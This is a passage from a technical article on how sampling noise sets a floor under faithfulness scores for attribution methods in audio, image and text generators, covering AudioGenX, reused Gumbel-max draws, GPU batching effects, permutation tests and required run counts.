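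Using more prompts or seeds won't lower this floor. It makes the average more precise, but in the example the average converges to 0.4 rather than 0. Switching to Jensen–Shannon divergence lowers the floor from 0.879 to 0.184 but doesn't remove it.

Two changes to the procedure remove the floor, but each has a limitation. First, an evaluator can choose to track "dog" before generating anything. The label then averages 0.5 in both the original clips and the reruns, so the average difference is 0. This works only if the choice comes first. A developer who picks out a clip because it contains thunder, and then tracks "thunder", has selected a clip where that label is unusually high, so the floor returns. Second, an evaluator can average the label probabilities over many clips from each prompt and compare the averages. Both prompts in the example average (0.5, 0.5), so the KL is 0, but the comparison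 no longer involves the particular clip that the attribution was supposed to explain.

Sampled text has a floor for the same reason. In the nursing question from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time, so two sampled answers to the unaltered question will differ 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 38% of the time. That is nearly two thirds of the roughly 60% rate at which answers differ after the gender swap.

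### How AudioGenX learns an explanation

The rerun scores come from the evaluation of AudioGenX, whose method explains what the other numbers in that evaluation mean. AudioGenX works on one audio token at a time. For each step of the clip, it trains a small neural network (the paper calls it the Explainer) from scratch:

1. The Explainer outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each text token. A function at the end pushes the values towards 0 or 1, but they can still fall in between, which is why the paper calls the result a soft mask.
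2. The decoder runs the step twice, scaling its cross-attention weights first as in the keep test and then as in the remove test.
3. AudioGenX compares the decoder's internal vector from each run with the vector from the unaltered decoder, using cosine similarity.
4. Training adjusts the Explainer and repeats the process, for 50 rounds in total.

Call the unaltered vector e. The two losses, which training tries to make as low as possible, are:

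factual loss = −cos(e, e<sub>kept</sub>)

counterfactual loss = cos(e, e<sub>removed</sub>)

The factual loss is lowest when the kept tokens reproduce the original vector, and the counterfactual loss is lowest when removing them turns the vector as far as possible from its original direction. Two more terms penalise large masks, so the Explainer can't give every token a high value. Averaging the masks over all the steps gives one value per text token for the whole clip, and averaging over a shorter interval explains that interval. One explanation takes about 63 seconds, compared with 7 for the fastest alternative that Kang and colleagues tried.

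Training involves no sampling, because the vectors are taken before the random draw. The seed matters when AudioGen generates the original clip and when the evaluator generates new clips to test the explanation.

### The experiment

Kang and colleagues took 1,000 random test captions from AudioCaps, a collection of sound clips with written descriptions, and used 100 other captions to choose the method's settings. AudioGen generated a five-second clip from each test caption. After the researchers computed the explanations, they applied each mask, generated five clips with different seeds, and scored them with PaSST.

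The researchers compared AudioGenX with five other masks. One was random. Two came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, taken either at the vector for the audio token (Grad-CAM-a) or at the last cross-attention layer (Grad-CAM-e). The fourth came from AtMan, which suppresses one text token at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the original output. The fifth came from the method by Chefer and colleagues, which combines gradients with attention weights across layers. To measure the floor, they generated five clips from each caption without a mask.

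| Mask | Fid<sub>F</sub> (lower is better) | KL<sub>F</sub> (lower is better) | Fid<sub>CF</sub> (higher is better) | KL<sub>CF</sub> (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reruns) | 0.128 | 1.318 | not given | not given |
| Random | 0.196 | 1.884 | 0.195 | 1.932 |
| Grad-CAM-e | 0.204 | 1.858 | 0.235 | 2.457 |
| Grad-CAM-a | 0.240 | 2.285 | 0.192 | 1.951 |
| AtMan | 0.195 | 2.010 | 0.222 | 2.198 |
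| Chefer and colleagues | 0.198 | 1.899 | 0.229 | 2.348 |
| AudioGenX, factual loss only | 0.145 | 1.542 | 0.360 | 3.658 |
| AudioGenX, counterfactual loss only | 0.143 | 1.514 | 0.385 | 3.977 |
| AudioGenX, one averaged mask per clip | 0.137 | 1.418 | 0.402 | 4.183 |
| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 1.416 | 0.405 | 4.259 |

(The paper also reports the average size of each mask, which affects both tests.)

### Reading the scores against the floor

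On the keep test, a method can be scored by how much of the gap between the random mask and the floor it closes. For fidelity, the gap is 0.196 − 0.128 = 0.068, and AudioGenX closes 0.064 of it, about 94%. For KL, the gap is 0.566, and AudioGenX closes 0.468 of it, about 83%.

The remaining difference in fidelity, 0.004, is no larger than the ±0.004 the paper reports for each average. By this measure, the clips change about as much with the mask as without it. The remaining difference in KL, 0.098, is about three times the ± reported for each average. KL also reflects less prominent sounds, so the masks may be weakening some of those while leaving the main sound unchanged.

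The four older methods did no better than chance on the keep test. AtMan closed about 1% of the gap in fidelity but did worse than the random mask on KL. Grad-CAM-e closed 5% of the gap in KL but did worse than the random mask on fidelity. The other two did worse than the random mask on both measures.

The paper reports no floor for the remove test, but the same floor applies. A mask that removes nothing leaves the prompt unchanged, so the new clips are reruns of it, and both tests score clips with the same formulas. No effect on the remove test therefore corresponds to a fidelity of 0.128 and a KL of 1.318, not zero.

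Subtracting the floor raises the ratio between AudioGenX's remove scores and the random mask's. AudioGenX's fidelity of 0.405 is about twice the random mask's 0.195, but the amounts above the floor are 0.277 and 0.067, so AudioGenX disrupts the output about four times as much by this measure. For KL, the amounts above the floor are 2.941 and 0.614, a ratio of nearly five.

Subtracting the floor also makes Grad-CAM-e, one of the older methods, compare better with random. Its remove fidelity of 0.235 is only 20% better than random's, but after subtraction its effect is 0.107 against random's 0.067, or 60% larger. Kang and colleagues write that the other methods "fail to generate meaningful counterfactual audio", which seems right for Grad-CAM-a and a little harsh for Grad-CAM-e.

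### How an explanation can score below the floor

The rerun scores are the keep-test scores of a mask that marks the whole prompt and so changes nothing. This mask gets a perfect 0 when the evaluator holds the output fixed, but it scores at the floor when the evaluator regenerates the output. Kang and colleagues describe the rerun scores as the lower bound for the keep test, but other masks can score lower.

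Change the earlier example so that the dog dominates 70% of clips and the rain dominates 30%. Now compare reruns with a mask that always produces the dog kind:

| Original clip | Share of originals | Average fidelity of reruns | Average fidelity of the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog dominates | 70% | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0 |
| Rain dominates | 30% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.8 |
| All | 100% | 0.336 | 0.24 |

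The mask scores better than the floor, and therefore better than a perfect explanation, even though it has eliminated 30% of what the prompt can produce. Its KL is also better, at 0.527 compared with 0.738. It does this by always matching the common clips and never matching the rare ones.

The same thing happens at values other than 0.7. If the more common kind appears with probability p, two runs of the full prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A mask that always gives the common kind differs from the original with probability 1 − p, which is smaller whenever p is between one half and 1. With p at 0.9, the floor is 0.144 and the collapsed mask scores 0.08.

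KL can also be misleading, since a muddled clip can score well on it. Suppose a mask always produces a clip with both sounds at the same level, which the classifier scores as (0.5, 0.5). The mask's fidelity is 0.4, worse than the floor of 0.336. But its KL is 0.368, about half the floor of 0.738, because the clip avoids the near-zero probabilities that push KL up.

A score below the floor can also be legitimate. In the water and birds example from Kang and colleagues, the method gave "birds" a low value for the clip that had no birdsong. Suppose half of the clips from that prompt contain birdsong, and the classifier gives the two kinds the same 0.9 and 0.1 as before. For a clip without birdsong, the mask suppresses "birds", so the new clips have no birdsong either and always match. For a clip with birdsong, suppose the mask works like the full prompt, so the new clips match half the time.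 The average fidelity is then 0.2, against a floor of 0.4. The score is lower because the mask carries information about the particular clip that the prompt alone leaves to chance. An explanation of one clip should be able to include such information.

AudioGenX's near-tie with the floor could mean that the masks preserve everything the prompt does, or that they do some damage but offset it by making the clips less varied. The published averages are consistent with both explanations. Listening to the five clips from one masked prompt, or measuring how much their labels differ from one another, would help show which is right.

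Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use a score that takes variety into account. Their method replaces a token with a close neighbour, samples many responses to the original and altered prompts, and turns each response into a vector. It then computes the energy distance:

energy distance = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between a response to the original prompt and one to the altered prompt. B, a seed floor, is the average distance between two responses to the original prompt, and C is the same quantity for the altered prompt.

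In the dog and rain example, suppose the distance between two clips is 0 if they are of the same kind and 1 otherwise. For the perfect explanation, A, B and C are all 0.42, so the energy distance is 0. For the mask that always gives the dog, A is 0.3, B is 0.42 and C is 0, so the energy distance is 0.18. The perfect explanation now scores better than the mask, as it should.

However, the energy distance compares two whole distributions of outputs. It would penalise the mask that suppresses "birds", because the full prompt sometimes produces birdsong and the masked prompt never does. This makes it suitable for studying what a prompt tends to produce. Questions about the original clip are better answered by comparing outputs with that clip and reading the result alongside the floor for that comparison.

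Anyone implementing the method should also check the averages B and C. In the published formula, B includes each response's comparison with itself, which always gives a distance of 0. With ten responses, these make up ten of the 100 comparisons, so the floor comes out 10% too low.

### What the floor depends on

The floor of 0.128 is an average over 1,000 captions, and the floor for a single prompt can be far from it. A prompt for a siren may give nearly the same labels with every seed, while a prompt with several competing sounds may give different labels each time.

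Seed-to-seed variation can be uneven in language models' answers to medical questions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3.1 yes-or-no triage questions about 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They drew ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each altered one, for example with the patient's gender swapped. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets' shares of "yes" answers.

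To find the floor, they pooled the 20 answers for a patient, split them at random into two groups of ten and computed the divergence between the groups, then repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. Two groups of ten rarely have exactly the same share of "yes", so this average is above zero even if the alteration has no effect. If all 20 answers agree, though, the floor for that patient is exactly zero. With the 70-billion-parameter model, all 20 answers agreed for at least 73 of the 100 patients for every question and alteration, so the whole floor came from the other 27 or fewer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the number of patients with any disagreement ranged from 10 to 80, mostly depending on the question.

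The floor also differed between the two models. On the question of whether patients could manage at home, swapping the gender gave almost the same divergence in both, 0.0201 and 0.0192. But the larger model's floor was less than half the smaller one's, so the divergence was distinguishable from chance only for the larger model.

Even for one prompt, the floor depends on which clip the evaluator starts from. In the table above, reruns score 0.24 against a clip dominated by the dog and 0.56 against one dominated by the rain. People often ask for an explanation because an output surprised them, and a surprising output is likely to be one the prompt seldom produces. Its floor will be high, and an average over ordinary clips would understate it.

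The floor also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the random draw favors probable options. If a single draw decides between the two kinds of clip at 0.7 and 0.3, halving the temperature squares both numbers and rescales them to 0.84 and 0.16. The fidelity floor then falls from 0.336 to 0.210. Greedy decoding reduces it to zero. An evaluator who measures the floor at one temperature and the explanations at another could mistake a difference in settings for an effect.

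The classifier can change the floor without any change in the clips. Go back to the version in which the prompt gives each kind of clip half the time, and suppose three classifiers recognise both kinds correctly but with different confidence:

| Probabilities for one kind of clip (reversed for the other) | Fidelity floor | KL floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.041 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.879 |
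| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.49 | 2.252 |

For the same sounds, the KL floor rises more than fiftyfold from the first classifier to the last. A classifier that gave both kinds of sound the same label would produce a floor of zero, although listeners could easily tell the clips apart. An evaluator therefore cannot use a floor measured with one classifier, or one way of normalising the labels, to interpret scores computed with another.

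Hardware can also add variation. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that generating images in batches changed nearly every output across six text-to-image models, even when the prompt and seed stayed the same. The reruns and the altered prompts should therefore be run on the same type of GPU, with the same batch size and numerical precision.

### Computing a floor for each prompt

For all these reasons, an evaluator should compute the floor separately for each prompt, and against the same original clip that the test uses. The average effect doesn't change, since subtracting the floors one by one and then averaging gives the same result as subtracting the average floor. But the average can hide effects in opposite directions:

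| Prompt | Floor | Keep-test fidelity | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clear sound | 0.02 | 0.12 | +0.10 |
| Two competing sounds | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

On average this explanation looks as good as the full prompt. In fact it damages the output of the first prompt and has probably collapsed the variety of the second. (A floor of 0.30 is what two kinds of clip with chances of 75% and 25% would give, and 0.20 is the score of a mask that always produces the more common kind.)

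Five reruns are too few to judge a single prompt. If the two kinds of clip are equally likely, each rerun scores either 0 or 0.8, and an average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.18. These errors mostly cancel out over 1,000 prompts, so five reruns per prompt can be enough for a benchmark average. Someone who wants to explain one clip needs many more.

Measuring the floor adds a modest amount of computation to a benchmark because every method can share the same reruns. At five clips for each of 1,000 prompts, the floor takes 5,000 clips. Running the factual and counterfactual tests on the nine masks in the AudioGenX table at the same rate takes 90,000.

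### Seed variation in studies of images, music and text

Image generators can be more sensitive to the seed than to the words an evaluator wants to test. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, studied attacks that try to recover the secret prompt behind an image. They found that, on three common measures of image distance, a new seed changed the image more than a change in the prompt's style words did, so the attacks often failed unless the attacker knew the seed. A remove test on a style word would have the same problem, because the word's effect could be smaller than the floor.

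*SHIFT* (2026) reports both the effect of a method that removes concepts from an image generator and the variation across seeds. With 80 prompts and nine seeds, images of the cartoon dog Snoopy had a CLIP score (a measure of how well an image matches a text) of 28.01 ± 0.24 before the method removed Snoopy and 14.38 ± 1.52 after. The drop of 13.63 is about nine times the larger spread, so seed variation can't explain it.

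The same check is less decisive for the concepts the method was supposed to leave alone. The score for "dog" fell from 24.70 ± 0.30 to 24.36 ± 0.15, which could be chance by itself. The paper still treats the drop as real because the scores for all five of these concepts fell, by up to 1.26 points.

The spreads in *SHIFT* are a different quantity from AudioGenX's floor. The CLIP score compares each image with a text chosen in advance, not with an earlier image, so changing the seed makes the score vary but doesn't raise or lower it on average. An evaluator can therefore report the spread beside the effect without subtracting a floor. Music can also be scored against fixed targets. *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (2026), a study of how instructions affect the key and beat grouping of generated music, describes an earlier evaluation that compared the keys and beat counts of the clips with those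 specified for the generator. For a remove test on the words "in G major", the natural comparison would be how often the full prompt produces G major.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times with different training seeds and evaluated each version with ten sampling seeds. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Switching the sampling seed changed the FID by about 0.4% of its value, while retraining changed it by about 1.3%.

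These percentages are small partly because FID compares large sets of images, so most differences between individual images cancel out. Differences don't cancel out this way in a test that compares pairs of clips. The retraining result also matters for attribution tests, because a seed floor covers the variation of only one trained model. A developer who retrains that model can't assume that the floor, or the ranking of attribution methods, will stay the same.

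For text, *What's the Difference?* (2025) presents a method that separates systematic changes from random variation by searching large sets of outputs for human-readable patterns of tokens that appear systematically more often after a change to the prompt or the model. If a remove test scores well above the floor, an evaluator could use these patterns to see how the outputs changed.

Exceeding the floor shows only that an alteration had some effect. Yang and colleagues tested four alterations on three questions and two models, and 14 of the 24 combinations exceeded the floor. They also compared the alterations with paraphrases that changed about as many tokens but were supposed to preserve the meaning. Only two of the 14 effects were clearly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The second comparison used a different statistic and was more demanding, which may explain part of the drop,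 but Yang and colleagues didn't try to separate the causes. Still, the floor measures only the variation that occurs when the prompt stays exactly the same, so it can't account for any tendency of the model to react to rewording in general.

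## Separating the explanation's effect from sampling noise

Measuring the seed floor shows how much of a score could be due to chance but doesn't remove that chance. One way to remove it is to reuse the original run's random draws in the altered run. Alternatively, the evaluator can sample many outputs from each prompt and test whether the two sets differ, or count how often a characteristic, such as barking, appears in each set.

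### Reusing the random draws

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, reuse the draws with a sampling procedure called Gumbel-max. At each step, the sampler draws a separate random number u for every token from the Gumbel distribution. (A computer can do this by taking a random r between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln r).) It then adds each token's number to the logarithm of that token's probability p and picks the highest total:

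next token = the token t with the largest ln p<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>

This selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. For example, a token with probability 0.7 is selected over the only alternative unless the alternative's random number is larger by more than ln(0.7/0.3), which happens 30% of the time.

Suppose AudioGen is choosing between a token that starts a bark and one that continues the rain, and the random numbers are 0.2 for the bark and 0.5 for the rain. An altered prompt changes the probabilities but keeps these numbers:

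| Prompt | Probabilities (bark, rain) | Totals (bark, rain) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.16, −0.70 | bark |
| Without "while" | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.31, −0.42 | bark |
| Without "dog barks" | 0.05, 0.95 | −2.80, 0.45 | rain |

With fresh random numbers, two runs of the full prompt would make different choices at this step 42% of the time, and a run without "while" would differ from the original 46% of the time. With reused numbers, these figures are 0% and 10%. Reusing the numbers removes the differences due to sampling noise, and the remaining 10% equals the change in the bark's probability.

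With more than two tokens, Gumbel-max has counterfactual stability, meaning that a different token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. If the original token's probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 and a rival's fell from 0.29 to 0.26, the rival could not replace it. Chatzi and colleagues point out that samplers restricted to the k most probable tokens, like AudioGen's, lose this guarantee. With k at 2, the rival might have ranked third and been excluded before the alteration, then ranked second after it. It could then be chosen because its random number was already high.

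Storing a random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so the method stores the random number generator's internal state at each step and recreates the numbers from it. Setting the same seed is not enough when generation restarts partway through an output, as it does in Chatzi and colleagues' work, because a freshly seeded generator would supply the numbers used for the first token.

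They tested the method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, using 2,000 questions from real chats. In each answer they replaced one randomly chosen token and had the model regenerate the rest twice, once with fresh random numbers and once with the original ones. They compared each version with the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original for both models, with and without top-k and similar restrictions. The benefit may be smaller in a remove test, which changes the prompt, not the output, and so can change the probabilities from the first token.

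### Intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation Chatzi and colleagues use, distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals, and a remove test can examine either. An intervention changes the cause and observes the outcome with all randomness drawn anew. A counterfactual question is about an event that has already happened. Answering it means working out the background conditions of that event, changing the cause, and predicting the outcome under the same conditions. For a generative model, those conditions include the random draws.

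A remove test with new seeds is therefore an intervention, despite the name "counterfactual test". In the example above, it would show that deleting "while" lowers the chance of a bark from 70% to 60%. The counterfactual question is whether a particular bark would still have happened without "while". The answer is yes for six in seven of the clips with a bark (0.6/0.7), and the recorded random numbers determine which ones. Since an attribution is meant to explain one clip, the counterfactual question fits it better.

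Chatzi and colleagues show that the difference can matter in a study of bias. Llama 3 generated census records for 114 fictional people, listing each person's sex before their income. The median income was exactly the same for men and women, but this comparison hid an effect of sex. When the researchers changed a person's sex and reused the same random numbers, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

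The counterfactual answer also depends on the sampler. A simpler sampler than Gumbel-max lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the draw is 0.65, which selects B. If an alteration changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.52 and 0.38, the same draw selects C, although B gained proportionally more than C. Gumbel-max would have kept B. Both samplers follow the model's probabilities, so the outputs alone can't show which counterfactual is right. An evaluator who runs the model can record what its sampler did, but someone using a commercial model usually can't. Chatzi and colleagues cite an argument by Haugh and Singal that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

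### Divergence after the first different token

Reusing the random draws helps only while the two outputs match. In one example, Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who seeks a treasure and ends up alone. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With fresh random numbers, the new story departed from the original after three words. With the original random numbers, it matched for 28 words, until the model wrote "she" where the original had "Lyra". After that, Maeve wished for her lost love, who came back to her.

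Even a small alteration will usually cause such a split in a long output. If it changes 2% of token choices despite the shared random numbers, half of the outputs will have diverged by the 35th token and 87% by the 100th. After that, the model is continuing a different text, so the random numbers for step 40, for example, may apply to a different part of the sentence. The stories also changed when the researchers renamed the ship or removed the word "trusty".

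An unaltered prompt scores exactly zero, but this can be a misleading baseline because deleting an unimportant word may score nearly as high as a new seed would. It is more informative to check where the outputs first differ, and the model's probabilities at that point, than to compare the complete outputs.

### The same seed on a GPU

Reusing random numbers also assumes that the same prompt gives the same probabilities each time, which can fail on a GPU. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a GPU, the order can depend on the shape of the data, including how many prompts are processed together.

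*Reproducible by Seed?* shows how far batching changes an image. The researchers compared each image generated alone with the version from a batch, usually of eight, by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Some of the six generators were diffusion models and others were autoregressive, generating the image token by token. These are the average results for some of them:

| Model and number format | Type | 10 prompts per set | 100 prompts per set |
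| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiDream-O1, bf16 (16-bit) | diffusion | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein, bf16 | diffusion | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| HiDream-O1, fp8 (8-bit) | diffusion | 0.748 | 0.686 |
| Emu3.5, bf16 | autoregressive | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| Emu3.5, int8 (8-bit) | autoregressive | 0.551 | 0.597 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, bf16, sampled | autoregressive | 0.261 | 0.400 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, bf16, greedy | autoregressive | 0.229 | 0.418 |

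Only HiDream-O1 in bf16 and int8 gave bit-identical images in every case. For the image generator SDXL in bf16, all 2,504 batched images differed from their single-image versions, with an average similarity of 0.876. Janus-Pro's images still varied under greedy decoding, so an evaluator can't assume that turning sampling off makes the noise floor zero.

The differences start out tiny. When the researchers compared one layer of Janus-Pro's computation for a batch of eight with that for a single prompt, the results differed at one of 62 positions, in 11 of 8,192 values, by at most about 0.001. They suggest that such a difference occasionally flips a token when two are nearly tied, which changes the context for every later token. The same divergence occurs in Captain Maeve's story, but the evidence that this is the general cause is limited. The study didn't include audio, though AudioGen also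 generates its output token by token.

Most images generated in a batch differed from those generated alone but were equally good. Some were worse. For example, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard with the right digits when generating it alone but the wrong digits in a batch. An evaluator who generated the original image alone, and the images for prompts with deleted words in batches, could mistakenly attribute the wrong digits to the deletions.

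Rerunning a generation with the same seed and nothing else changed gave bit-identical output in every check. For Janus-Pro, with prompts padded to a fixed length, an image generated in a batch of eight stayed the same whichever other prompts were in the batch. Changing the GPU was as disruptive as batching, and none of 100 Janus-Pro images matched between two GPU models. Anyone reusing random draws should therefore first regenerate the original output on the hardware and batch size planned for the test. Deleting words also shortens the prompt, which may change the rounding, so it is safer to pad both prompts to the same length.

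### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

An evaluator who can't control the random draws can sample many outputs and ask whether the two prompts produce detectably different sets. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, call their version distribution-based perturbation analysis. It comes from the same researchers as the energy distance method and needs only the model's outputs:

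1. Sample k outputs from the original prompt and k from the altered one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original outputs, and of every pair with one output from each set. Rauba and colleagues mostly use the cosine similarity of text embeddings. With k at 5, this gives 10 pairs within the original set and 25 between the sets.
3. Measure how far the distribution of within-set similarities is from the distribution of between-set similarities, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the effect size.
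4. Pool all 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and recompute the divergence. Repeat this B times.

The p-value estimates how often a random split gives a divergence at least as large as the observed one:

p = (1 + number of splits with a divergence at least as large) / (1 + B)

If the alteration has no effect, all 2k outputs come from the same distribution, so the real split is just one of the possible random splits. The test compares these splits without generating new outputs.

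Ten outputs can be split into two labelled groups of five in only 252 ways, so an exact p-value based on all the splits can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004, however large the effect. If all five original clips contain only a dog and all five altered clips contain only rain, two splits separate them perfectly (one with the groups swapped), so the exact p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. An exact p-value below 0.001 requires at least seven outputs in each group.

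This limit matters more when an evaluator tests each word in a prompt. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 13 words, the threshold is 0.0038, so no word could reach significance with five outputs per prompt.

An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarity scores instead of the outputs. With five outputs per prompt, there are more than 183 million ways to divide the 35 scores into groups of 10 and 25, which allows far smaller p-values. But each output appears in several pairs, so the scores are correlated, and the smaller p-values don't reflect extra evidence. The 2025 version shuffles the outputs for this reason.

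### What the permutation test can miss

The test in the 2025 paper never compares the altered outputs with one another, so it can miss a change that makes them less varied. Suppose the full prompt produces a dog clip or a rain clip equally often, and the altered prompt always produces rain. Two original clips are of the same kind half the time, and so are an original clip and an altered one. The two distributions of similarities are identical, so the effect size is zero, and taking more samples won't reveal that the dog clips have disappeared. The energy distance detects the change because it also compares the altered outputs with one another.

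The choice of similarity function also affects the result. Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to make no difference and roles such as comedian or child to change the answers. With OpenAI's Ada embeddings, the doctor instruction had an effect size of 0.21, which was not significant. With three other embedding models, the effect sizes were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.03, all significant at p < 0.001. Effect sizes from different embedding models therefore can't be compared directly, and a larger one can be weaker evidence of an effect.

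The choice of measure for the distance between the distributions can also change whether an effect is significant. In Rauba and colleagues' results, the effect was significant for two of the eight roles under Jensen–Shannon divergence and for all eight under the energy distance on cosine similarity, although they describe significance as fairly consistent across six measures. The true answer is unknown, so the energy distance could be more sensitive or could be picking up differences that don't matter.

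In a remove test, a low p-value supports the claim that deleting the marked words changed the output. In a keep test, the evaluator hopes to find no difference, but a high p-value is weak evidence of this because it can also result from sampling too few outputs. In the healthcare experiment, no role had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens, which could mean that the effect had vanished or become too small to detect. A keep test therefore needs a preset limit on acceptable change and enough outputs to show that the change is below it.

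### Counting how often a characteristic appears

Often the evaluator cares about one characteristic, such as whether a clip contains a dog or a text is toxic. When Goethals and colleagues search for words to mask, for example, they combine a classifier's scores for many outputs into one number and compare it with a threshold.

For the "horrible short story about a dog", they compared the average sentiment with a threshold of zero, so "horrible" counted as an explanation. They note that the result depends on how the user poses the question. A user who wanted almost no very negative stories would have got a different explanation or none, because some very negative stories remained even without "horrible". For toxicity, they used the share of toxic outputs, because even a few are a problem and an average would hide them.

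This approach doesn't need a similarity function, but it needs enough runs. Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs per condition for toxicity and 10 for political leaning and sentiment. In one political example, they had two language models write news stories from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". For each model, the classifier labelled the story right-leaning in 8 of 10 runs, and an explanation had to bring that number below 5.

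For Llama 3.1 8B, masking "RFK" lowered the count to 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the drop could be due to chance. For OLMo 2 1B, masking "Trump" gave 0 of 10 and masking "to" gave 1 of 10. The drop for "to" is hard to explain by chance alone (p is about 0.005, before any correction for testing several words), but "to" probably didn't make the stories right-leaning. Underscores in the headline may have changed the model's writing whichever word they replaced.

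A ten-run threshold can easily produce false explanations. Suppose a headline gives right-leaning stories 60% of the time and masking any single word makes no difference. Ten runs will still give fewer than five right-leaning stories 17% of the time. If the headline has ten words and the algorithm tries each one, there is an 84% chance that at least one will wrongly count as an explanation.

Goethals and colleagues tested their explanations on new prompts. They took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and found 100 new headlines with many of these words. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories for 49.8% of them, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. This is good evidence that the explanations as a group contained real information, even if some individual ones were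 noise.

The evidence is weaker for sentiment, where the explanations consisted of whole sentences. Paraphrasing those sentences lowered the average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement came from rewording in general.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each prompt to tell two rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> apart:

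n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Rate with the full prompt | Rate with the altered prompt | Runs per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 50% | 30% | 91 |
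| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 50% | 45% | 1,562 |
| 6% | 1% | 209 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With only ten runs per prompt, the chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% is about 7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

Testing each word requires many more clips. For the six words of "a dog barks while rain falls", the evaluator needs one set of runs for the full prompt and one for each of the six altered prompts, a total of 2,695 clips. Correcting for six tests raises this to 4,158.

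Reusing the random draws can reduce the number of clips needed. Suppose one token decides whether a clip contains a dog, and deleting a word from the prompt lowers that token's probability from 50% to 40%. With shared Gumbel numbers, the two clips in a pair differ only 10% of the time, always because the dog has disappeared. Six such pairs, with none in the opposite direction, give a p-value of 0.03. With about 78 pairs, the chance of getting at least six is 80%, so the evaluator needs roughly a fifth as many clips as with independent draws. The saving shrinks when the characteristic depends on many tokens, since the outputs may diverge before the tokens that matter.

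### A noise floor and ceiling for attributions

Noise affects the attributions as well as the tests. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can explain a closed model by studying an open one. They used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt. A sentence's attribution was the resulting change in the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They used r², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship, to measure how well one model's attributions predicted another's.

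For a typical pair among the eleven models, r² was 0.718 for the predictions but only 0.451 for the attributions. So models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Chlenski and colleagues compared the 0.451 with a floor of 0.175, which they got by shuffling the attributions, and a ceiling of at least 0.913, which they got by resampling five times.

The floor is surprisingly high, since completely random shuffling of 27,516 deletions should give an r² near zero. The shuffle presumably kept some structure, such as which prompt each attribution belonged to. Comparing 0.451 with zero would overestimate how much of the agreement was about particular sentences. The models are about 37% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

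Sampling noise puts a ceiling on the agreement we can measure. If repeated attributions for one model agree with an r² of 0.913, two equally noisy models that rely on exactly the same sentences would also score about 0.913. Dividing by this ceiling raises the typical agreement from 0.451 to at most 0.494, so noise explains little of the disagreement between models.

These figures measure agreement between two models' attributions, not the faithfulness of either. The repeat-run check is also useful for faithfulness tests. If the scores for individual prompts change a lot when an evaluator reruns a remove test, they will correlate weakly with any other measure of faithfulness, even if both measures are sound.

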